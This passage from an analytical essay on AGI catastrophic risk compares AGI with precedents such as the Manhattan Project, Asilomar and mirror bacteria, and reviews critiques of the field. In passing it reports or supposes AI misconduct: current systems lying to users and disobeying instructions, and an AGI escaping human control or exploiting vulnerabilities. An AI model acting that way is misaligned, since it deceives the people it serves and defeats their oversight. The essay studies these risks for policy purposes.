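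Baum counts the first nuclear test as an early case of his downside dilemma. The physicists could largely resolve the dilemma by calculation because they knew which reaction would be dangerous and what conditions it required. Nobody can do an equivalent calculation for the goals of an AGI. The case is therefore more useful for showing how AGI developers should check their work than for predicting what they will find.

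### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew of a process that could sustain one. He patented it in 1934 and persuaded the British Admiralty to keep the patent secret. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary". The patent contained many wrong ideas, and no experiment supported it.

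German chemists discovered fission in December 1938. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, describes how Szilard then tried to stop physicists from publishing anything that would help Germany build a bomb. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it was to assume the worst and take precautions. Ord noticed the same misunderstanding about the word "conservative" at a 2015 conference on AI, where AI researchers used it to mean expecting slow progress and people who worked on safety used it to mean preparing for fast progress.

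Fermi agreed to accept a majority vote, and the Columbia group asked its journal to delay its papers. Leading British physicists and a laboratory in Washington also promised to cooperate. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. They doubted that everyone would comply, feared losing credit and research money to those who didn't, and had read an American news release that wrongly implied the secret was already out. In April 1939 they published an estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons, easily enough for a chain reaction. Britain and Germany soon had official research programs.

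A plan like Szilard's needs every group to agree. If each laboratory independently had a 10% chance of publishing anyway, five laboratories would keep the secret 59% of the time, and 50 would keep it about 0.5% of the time.

Szilard had more success in 1940. Fermi withheld his finding that carbon would work in a reactor, and Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper that pointed the way to a plutonium bomb. That summer a committee of physicists began screening all American papers on fission, without government involvement. German scientists measured carbon wrongly and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publication of Fermi's result might have changed the course of the war. Ord notes, as a reason for doubt, that Soviet physicists did publish on carbon and that countries that could have used the result apparently overlooked it. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a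 summary of Grace's case study, says that Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that this may have mattered little because Germany was far behind for other reasons.

AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* considers Szilard's patent a reasonably good match for AI safety work because the danger was novel and speculative and most scientists were not interested. But Szilard wanted Germany's enemies to get the bomb first, and he helped write the 1939 letter urging President Roosevelt to support the research. His campaign is a precedent for slowing down a rival rather than keeping a technology out of everyone's hands.

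Secrecy didn't stop spies for long, either. Ord estimates that an AI developer with security as good as at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, would still lose key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years. He concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside other AI research, because a leading developer could not count on having time for it at the end.

### The Asilomar conference

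In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The next step was to put the combined DNA into the bacterium, but another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected, and Berg stopped. New methods soon made this kind of work easy, and in July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary pause on some experiments. Grace (2015) reports in *The Asilomar Conference* that everybody complied, including scientists who disagreed with the pause.

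The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California, joined by journalists and by scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. The researchers replaced the pause with safety rules that became stricter as the apparent danger increased, and they put off a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research, made the rules a condition of funding. Companies followed them voluntarily.

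The danger turned out to be almost nonexistent, so nobody knows whether the rules would have prevented a disaster. They relied partly on weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory but proved hardier than their designers had believed. Grace also points out that the value of such rules depends on how bad a single failure would be. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month and the rules halve that rate. They would prevent half the illness if the organism causes stomach aches, but if it destroys civilization, they would delay that by only about a month.

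Participants and observers give several reasons for the agreement. The field was small and had little commercial money in it yet. Scientists wanted to regulate themselves before Congress regulated them, and on the last night a law professor frightened them with a talk about lawsuits. But Berg and others noticed that people tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were not. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his objection if the experiment had been his.

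Grace found that Asilomar resembled AI safety work in many ways but differed in two. First, eminent biologists led the effort, whereas AI researchers in 2015 rarely led work on AI risk. That difference has since shrunk; Hinton and Bengio, for example, signed the 2023 extinction statement. The second difference, which remains, is that the biologists were dealing with experiments they already wanted to do. Grace found little sign that they prepared for anything 15 years away. They also excluded biological weapons from the agenda.

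The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, deliberately modeled its 2017 Asilomar meeting on AI on the 1975 conference there about recombinant DNA. Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that it also copied the earlier conference's faults, starting with inviting a select group of experts to draw up the principles. In 2023 the institute called for developers to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading AI developer did so, unlike the biologists, who had kept to a pause of about seven months.

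### Mousepox and mirror life

Australian scientists who accidentally made mousepox deadlier had to decide whether to publish the result, and did so in a virology journal in 2001. The case for publishing was that defenders needed a warning and that earlier papers already contained much of the idea. The risk was that the same change might work in a virus that infects people. The episode helped persuade the US government to set up an advisory board on dual-use biology in 2004.

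No attack based on the paper is known after more than two decades, but this is only mild evidence that publishing it was right, since few people would want to make such a virus and fewer could. AI developers face a similar decision when a new model turns out to have an ability they did not intend. But they can test a model before releasing it and, unlike a journal article, a model can stay on the developer's own computers while other people use it.

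Mirror life is a closer precedent for preventing something before it exists. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life builds its proteins from left-handed molecules and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working toward mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. They also warned that the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. They thought nobody could make one for at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless strong new evidence showed it to be safe.

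Participants at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025 discussed the harder question of where research should stop. Individual mirror molecules could make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and the scientists who issued the warning wanted that work to continue. A mirror ribosome would make such molecules much easier to produce, but it would also be a major step toward a mirror cell. Restricting mirror ribosomes would therefore hinder work on these medicines now, while giving up the complete bacterium would sacrifice almost nothing.

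AGI has no equivalent of the complete bacterium, a final product that few people want and that is clearly separate from the useful steps before it. Each more capable AI system earns money, and nobody agrees on which one would be the first AGI.

### From gray goo to nanoparticles

Gray goo briefly became a political issue. Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* was about a swarm of nanomachines that kills people, and in 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about gray goo, though he later denied using the phrase. The same year the ETC Group, a Canadian campaigning organization, called for a moratorium on new nanomaterials, partly because nobody knew how toxic they were.

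The argument about nanoparticle toxicity lasted longer than the one about grey goo. The 2004 review by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended that regulators treat nanoparticles as new chemicals, since a substance can behave differently when its particles are very small. The European Union has required cosmetics makers to label nanomaterials since 2013, and chemical companies to supply specific safety data on them since 2020. In 2022 it banned the food additive titanium dioxide, which contains some nanoscale particles, because its experts could not rule out damage to DNA.

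People who think fears of AGI are exaggerated can cite gray goo as a lurid worry that gave way to sensible rules about real products. But regulators could safely ignore gray goo because nobody was close to building self-replicating machines, and AI has advanced far faster than molecular manufacturing did. Rules on particle toxicity would not have stopped a replicator. Similarly, rules against biased hiring software may be worthwhile and still offer no protection from a system that escapes human control.

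### When restraint held

Four conditions might explain why people held back in some of these cases. The table leaves out gray goo because nobody could build it.

| Case | Few actors | Physical bottleneck | Low commercial value | Calculable hazard | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Physicists checked, then tested the bomb |
| Fission papers, 1939 | Yes | Not for the experiments | No, the French hoped for nuclear power | No | Secrecy failed |
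| Fission papers, 1940 | Yes, within the US | Not for the experiments | No | Partly | Secrecy held for most American results |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No | At first | No | The pause held, and rules followed |
| Mousepox | One team | No | Fairly low | No | The team published |
| Mirror bacteria | Yes | Yes, for now | Yes | Partly | Nobody has made one |
| AGI | At the frontier | Yes, advanced chips | No | No | Undecided |

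AGI shares the first two conditions and lacks the other two. The physical bottleneck may matter most once an idea is public. The French paper revealed a central fact about fission, but the American project still employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and Ord estimates that separating uranium accounted for about 60% of its cost. Even with excellent spies, the Soviet Union did not have a bomb until 1949. A limited supply of advanced chips could similarly slow the training of an AGI.

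None of the four conditions guarantees restraint or is always necessary for it. The pause on recombinant DNA research held even though there was no physical bottleneck, since Berg later said the methods were soon simple enough for a high school. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so six cases are too few to determine which conditions matter.

In GCRI's *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, Baum and three colleagues compare AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. They draw a different lesson, that the success of a precaution often depends on the support of the people who stand to lose from it. This fits most of the cases above. Berg gave up his experiment, and some of the biologists who warned about mirror life gave up their projects. Joliot's team had a discovery to lose by staying silent, and published it. The fossil fuel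 industry had far more to lose and played down the dangers of warming. AI companies most resemble the fossil fuel industry in what they would have to sacrifice, although several of their leaders have publicly said that the danger is real.

### How much a handful of cases can show

Apart from mirror life, which is still undecided, the cases concern five feared catastrophes that did not happen: a burning atmosphere, a German atomic bomb, an escaped recombinant organism, a weapon based on the mousepox result and gray goo. This record is compatible with quite a high rate of disaster. Even if each catastrophe had an independent 45% chance of happening, there would still be about a 5% chance of avoiding all five. It is also doubtful that all five were equally likely. The burning atmosphere was physically impossible, so avoiding it took no luck, whereas a German bomb was possible and failed to appear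 for reasons that had little to do with Szilard.

These cases are also not a random sample. Grace acknowledges that the steps taken around Asilomar look effective partly because people picked them out afterward as the important ones. Wellerstein warns that popular histories make Szilard look wiser by leaving out his mistakes. The sample is missing scares that came to nothing and that nobody wrote about, and it could not include a case that ended in human extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

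The choice of precedent can also determine the conclusion. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* finds historical analogies for 13 dangers of superintelligence, and argues that a more capable newcomer usually remakes its surroundings and leaves the previous occupants powerless. Someone who reasons from human dominance over other animals will expect the worst from AGI, while someone who reasons from recombinant DNA will expect a false alarm. Which precedent fits better depends on whether AGI would act on its own goals, as humans do and *E. coli* does not, and history cannot answer that question because it is about AI.

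Ord treats the bomb more modestly, as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". A single case used this way can disprove a sweeping claim, but it doesn't give a probability for AGI. The 1974 pause disproves the idea that scientists never voluntarily stop promising research, and Castle Bravo disproves the idea that the best experts in a field can be trusted to get a dangerous calculation right.

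## Reviews and critiques of the literature itself

Anyone who argues from historical precedents can choose which cases to cite. Systematic reviewers give up some of that freedom by setting their search terms and inclusion rules in advance. Other scholars have criticized the field in essays, mainly for its assumptions about values and about how technology develops.

### What a systematic search found

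For *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), McLean, Read and colleagues searched three academic databases on 26 August 2020 for articles that combined a term such as "artificial general intelligence" or "technological singularity" with a word such as "risk" or "safety". They included only peer-reviewed journal articles in English that discussed the dangers of AI at or above human level. They excluded books, conference papers, preprints and commentaries.

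The search returned 136 records, or 97 without duplicates. Eleven met the criteria, and the team found five more through reference lists. The database search had therefore missed almost a third of the 16 eligible articles the team found, and both methods may have missed others.

Eight of the 16 papers were philosophical discussions. Two assessed whether existing risk standards and international law could cope with AGI, and one surveyed people about how AGI might affect 12 professions, self-driving cars and smart homes. Only five used models. One used Barrett and Baum's fault tree, which contains no probabilities. Another modeled the race to AGI as a contest in which every competitor invests but only the winner gains, and suggested a second prize to make the race less intense. A third used ecologists' predator-prey equations. None of the 16 tested how an actual AI system behaves.

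McLean and colleagues sorted the dangers into six categories: loss of control, unsafe goals, a race that produces unsafe systems, poor machine ethics, inadequate management by institutions, and threats to humanity's existence. The categories overlap a good deal. An AGI with unsafe goals that escapes control and kills everyone belongs in at least three of them, so adding up the risks in all six would not give the total risk.

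Thirteen of the articles did not specify what their AGI would be used for. McLean and colleagues consider this a serious limitation because most formal methods of risk assessment start from a description of a system's tasks and goals. They also found no work on defense or healthcare. Members of the team later studied defense in *When tomorrow comes*, in which Salmon, Baber and colleagues imagined an uncrewed combat aircraft run by an AGI. They used two methods to map the system and examine what happens if parts of it or the links between them break. They identified dangers including over-control and enfeeblement, as well as the familiar problem of bad goals.

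The total of 16 makes the subject look more neglected than it was, because the review excluded books and conference papers. That rules out Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as well as much of the best work in computer science. McLean and colleagues acknowledge the problem with excluding conferences. Still, an official who wanted peer-reviewed evidence in 2020 would have found very little. Researchers have since measured much more, through the uplift trials and large forecasting surveys, but the trials tested weaker systems and the surveys collected opinions.

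The review also found that authors used different terms, including "strong AI", "superintelligent AI" and "high-level machine intelligence", without a common definition. Standard terms would help but may not be enough. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that scholars dispute the concepts of intelligence and generality themselves.

### Who writes about these risks

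*Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) reviews the whole field for the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. One database contained 455 documents with the phrase "existential risk" and 131 with "global catastrophic risk", and the yearly number had risen sharply since about 2010. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8% of the publications, and authors in Africa for 1.1%.

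These counts are rough because the phrase "existential risk" also appears in articles about threats to a particular industry, and because the databases don't cover the reports, forum posts and shared Google documents that make up much of the field's output.

Sundaram and Mani also describe a study that grouped papers by how many references they shared. It found ten clusters, including one on AI, one on pandemics and one on emerging biotechnologies. None was named after nanotechnology, which fits its disappearance from the lists of risks. But nuclear weapons had no cluster of their own either, and scholars presumably still worry about them. The clusters reflect citation patterns, which are affected by funding as well as by how dangerous a technology is. According to Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2024), Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million to work on potential risks from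 AI and $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness by December 2021.

### The "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Kemp think that a small group's values have shaped the field. They call the field's dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in moving beyond present human biology. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of well-being, so they count creating more happy people as a gain. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some decisions, effects on the distant future should outweigh effects on people alive now.

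Cremer and Kemp trace the approach to Bostrom. In 2013 he expanded his definition of existential risk to include a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Under this definition, if people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology, that would count as an existential catastrophe, like extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would accept this. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They admit that an unpopular theory may still be correct, but they consider it dangerous to rely on one when the whole species bears the consequences.

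Their worry is easier to understand with numbers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could live in the future, a figure they take from Bostrom's work, and that some policy reduces the risk of losing that future by one part in 10²⁰. The expected gain in lives is

0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³²

which is vastly more than the number of people who have ever lived. Almost any sacrifice by the present generation would then seem worthwhile, even for a reduction in risk far too small to measure. Cremer and Kemp do not accuse most longtermists of wanting such sacrifices. They fear that someone with power could use the argument to justify them.

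However, one can worry about extinction without accepting any of this. Cremer and Kemp themselves say that many ethical theories give reasons to prevent it, such as the suffering of those who die. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. With a world population of eight billion, that means 240 million and about 30 million expected deaths respectively, not counting later generations.

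The criticism also applies to some estimates much more than others. The Oxford survey and the tournament defined outcomes by the number of deaths or survivors, so respondents didn't need a theory of the good future to answer. Ord's estimates concern the loss of humanity's potential, so readers with different ideas of that potential could disagree about what his one in six refers to. Cremer and Kemp recommend studying how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be. That would make the numbers easier to compare, but officials would still have to combine the two when setting a budget.

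### Whether technology can be stopped

Technological determinism is the belief that technologies develop along a more or less fixed path, whatever people decide. Cremer and Kemp see it in the preference for changing the order of inventions over banning dangerous ones. They note that *The Precipice* treats AI as the largest risk of the century but recommends research on aligned AGI rather than delaying or stopping AGI. They also doubt that planners could speed up some technologies and slow down others precisely enough, and think a ban might be simpler.

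Their main historical example is weather modification. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention then banned hostile uses of weather modification. Research seems to have declined afterward. The case shows that governments can abandon a military technology, but it is a fairly weak precedent for AI because weather modification was never as profitable or useful.

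The charge of determinism is also less accurate than it once was. The 2023 call for a pause and the AI Futures Project's plan for a delay both depend on people being able to change the timetable. Bostrom's doubts about this rest partly on a political claim about competition between developers, which evidence could overturn.

Cremer and Kemp want citizens' assemblies to examine proposals such as Bostrom's for worldwide surveillance. They argue that governments have often used emergencies to take powers and then kept them, and that diverse groups judge better than homogeneous ones. The tournament gives some reason to doubt the second claim for forecasting, since members of the public were much less accurate than experts or superforecasters, though they answered questionnaires rather than deliberating. Assemblies seem better suited to deciding which risks are worth taking, a question on which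 forecasters have no special authority.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Joy, Bostrom, Pamlin and Armstrong, and Ord all organized their work as lists of threats. Cremer and Kemp object that a list encourages people to ask whether each threat could kill everyone. They argue that this favors speculative dangers with a complete account of how that would happen over well-studied ones that would cause harm indirectly. Disaster researchers usually also ask who is exposed to a threat and how vulnerable they are.

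Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, express this as a product:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb, and exposure is how much the hazard and the weakness overlap. No one is exposed to an earthquake in an empty desert, and a city of well-built houses is not very vulnerable to one. Cremer and Kemp would add the response as a fourth factor, because a panicked or authoritarian reaction can itself do harm.

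An epidemic that someone starts with an AI system's help illustrates what the extra factors contribute. Many of the entries below come from *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, in which Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators of how well a country could withstand AI-related attacks. They group the indicators somewhat differently, counting crowding and travel as vulnerabilities.

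| Factor | In this epidemic | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Someone makes and releases a pathogen with AI advice | Safeguards on models, screening of DNA orders |
| Exposure | Crowded cities and heavy travel spread it | Early detection, isolation of cases |
| Vulnerability | Poor health and overstretched hospitals make it deadlier | Stockpiled medicines, spare hospital capacity |
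| Response | Officials hide the outbreak or misuse emergency powers | Plans that legislators approve beforehand |

GovAI estimated that a large gain in novices' skills would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. Suppose, purely for illustration, that such an epidemic would infect 500 million people and kill 1% of them. The expected toll is

1.0% × 500 million × 1% = 50,000 deaths a year

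Safeguards that removed half of the risk added by AI would lower the yearly chance to 0.575% and the toll to 28,750. Detection that halved the number of infections would lower the toll to 25,000, and would also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Perfect safeguards on AI would lower the toll to 7,500, but no further. A study of the hazard alone would leave out the benefits of detection.

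This approach also avoids some of the trouble over whether to count such a pandemic under AI or biotechnology, because a hospital needs the same spare beds either way. Lists are still useful, since someone has to know that synthetic DNA is a route to a pathogen before anyone can screen orders for it. Cremer and Kemp agree that researchers should keep studying hazards.

Measuring the other factors is difficult. Gandhi and colleagues tried their indicators on Australia and concluded that the country might benefit from better medical stockpiles and screening purchases of chemical and biological materials. They did not calculate an overall score, and without a standard for adequate resilience or scores for other countries, they could not tell whether Australia was well enough prepared.

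The multiplication also works better for epidemics than for a hostile superintelligence, which might exploit another vulnerability if one were removed. Exposure would still matter, because isolated communities would be hard to reach.

Parts of the field have already moved in this direction. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2023 United Nations report that defines hazards with escalation potential by the vulnerabilities and exposures that would turn them into global catastrophes. Sundaram and Mani report growing interest in how failures spread through connected systems.

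### Electricity instead of weapons

Most of the comparisons so far set AGI beside things that can kill people on a large scale. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI instead belongs with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, which change many parts of the economy. They consider AI important but expect its largest effects to take decades, because researchers have to invent methods, companies have to turn them into products, and people have to adopt the products, and each step has its own speed limit. They see AI as a tool that people can control without drastic policies, and they consider the usual notion of superintelligence incoherent.

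Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give more weight to rapid progress. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think AI's effects on society will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster while clinical trials still take years. They want people to ask whether trials could safely become faster, instead of assuming that superintelligence will remove the obstacle or that the obstacle should stay.

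The technology that AI is compared to affects which policies seem useful. Governments count the people who could build a weapon and try to keep that number small. If AI is more like electricity, which nearly everyone is supposed to use, the useful precedents are wiring codes, fuses and backup generators. Szilard's secrecy and the Asilomar pause become less relevant, and the slow electrification of factories becomes more relevant. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look beyond alignment and access restrictions. They favor resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover, and call it the most neglected defense.

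Resilience is becoming less neglected, at least as an idea. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes alignment as only one part of the puzzle. Jackson (2026), writing for RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, so a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how well it limits the harm they cause. Kapoor and colleagues also have some stake in calling resilience neglected, since their essay announces a new nonprofit that will work on it.

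Slow institutions are reassuring only about effects that require many people to adopt AI. If a thousand hospitals each take ten years to start using a system, patients will benefit slowly, but one group can use the same system to make a pathogen without waiting for the hospitals or a regulator's approval. The timing of a disaster may therefore depend on the most reckless user rather than the average one, who determines how fast the economy changes. Bottlenecks could even make matters worse by delaying a vaccine more than an attack. Slow adoption is a good reason to build resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues support, but a poor reason to expect the dangers to arrive gradually.

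It is also unclear how slow adoption will be. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to protect against the risks. If they are right, institutions are not slowing adoption much.

Opponents mostly object that AI may act on its own. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the 2025 essay is popular because people want it to be true, and calls for urgent work on governance and alignment. Prospect reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, says current systems sometimes disobey their instructions by lying to users. Such behavior, which has no parallel in electricity, is evidence against treating AI purely as a tool, though it is far from taking over the world.

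In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) argue that people learned to use earlier technologies safely by making mistakes, whereas humanity would probably get only one chance with a dangerous superintelligence. Their argument depends on whether superintelligence is possible, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay aims to describe the median outcome and gives no probabilities, so someone could agree with them that AI will most likely resemble electricity and still see a 10% chance that it kills a tenth of humanity.

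Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi complain instead, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), that today's debates about AI grow out of the science fiction of the 1990s. The central idea is older, since I. J. Good proposed the intelligence explosion in 1965. An idea's roots in fiction are also poor evidence for or against its feasibility. Szilard, for example, had read about atomic bombs in a novel by H. G. Wells before he thought of the chain reaction.

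### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru say that warnings about extinction divert attention from the harm AI already does, including misinformation, biased decisions and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, interviews and blog posts. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

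- it increases hype and investment
- it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they promote self-regulation
- it lets companies steer public discussion toward the future
- it leads politicians to legislate for future systems

The argument's next step is that these effects distract people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect has happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

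Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of doom. AI executives have a lot of influence over policy, as tobacco and energy executives did, but those executives usually played risks down. Politicians also kept working on present problems. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar abuses, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an analysis by the blogger Erich Grunewald, who found that both searches about AI ethics and funding for groups that work on it had held steady or grown.

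They conclude that the distraction argument lacks empirical support, but accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, the money a developer spends on removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

The evidence is good enough to reject the claim that present harms dropped off the agenda, but it can't show how much attention they would have received without warnings about extinction. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a year about AI's dangers, 90 of them on present harms. After a warning about extinction, they publish 300 a year, 150 of them on present harms. Coverage of present harms has risen by two-thirds, but its share has fallen from 90% to 50%. A critic could argue that the warning distracted from present harms, and a defender that it helped draw attention to them, but neither could prove it without knowing how many articles would have appeared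 without the warning.

Swoboda and colleagues rely mostly on events from 2023 and 2024, and one of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. A fairer test would compare budgets, laws and news coverage before and after prominent warnings, such as the extinction statement of May 2023, across several countries where the warnings received different amounts of attention.
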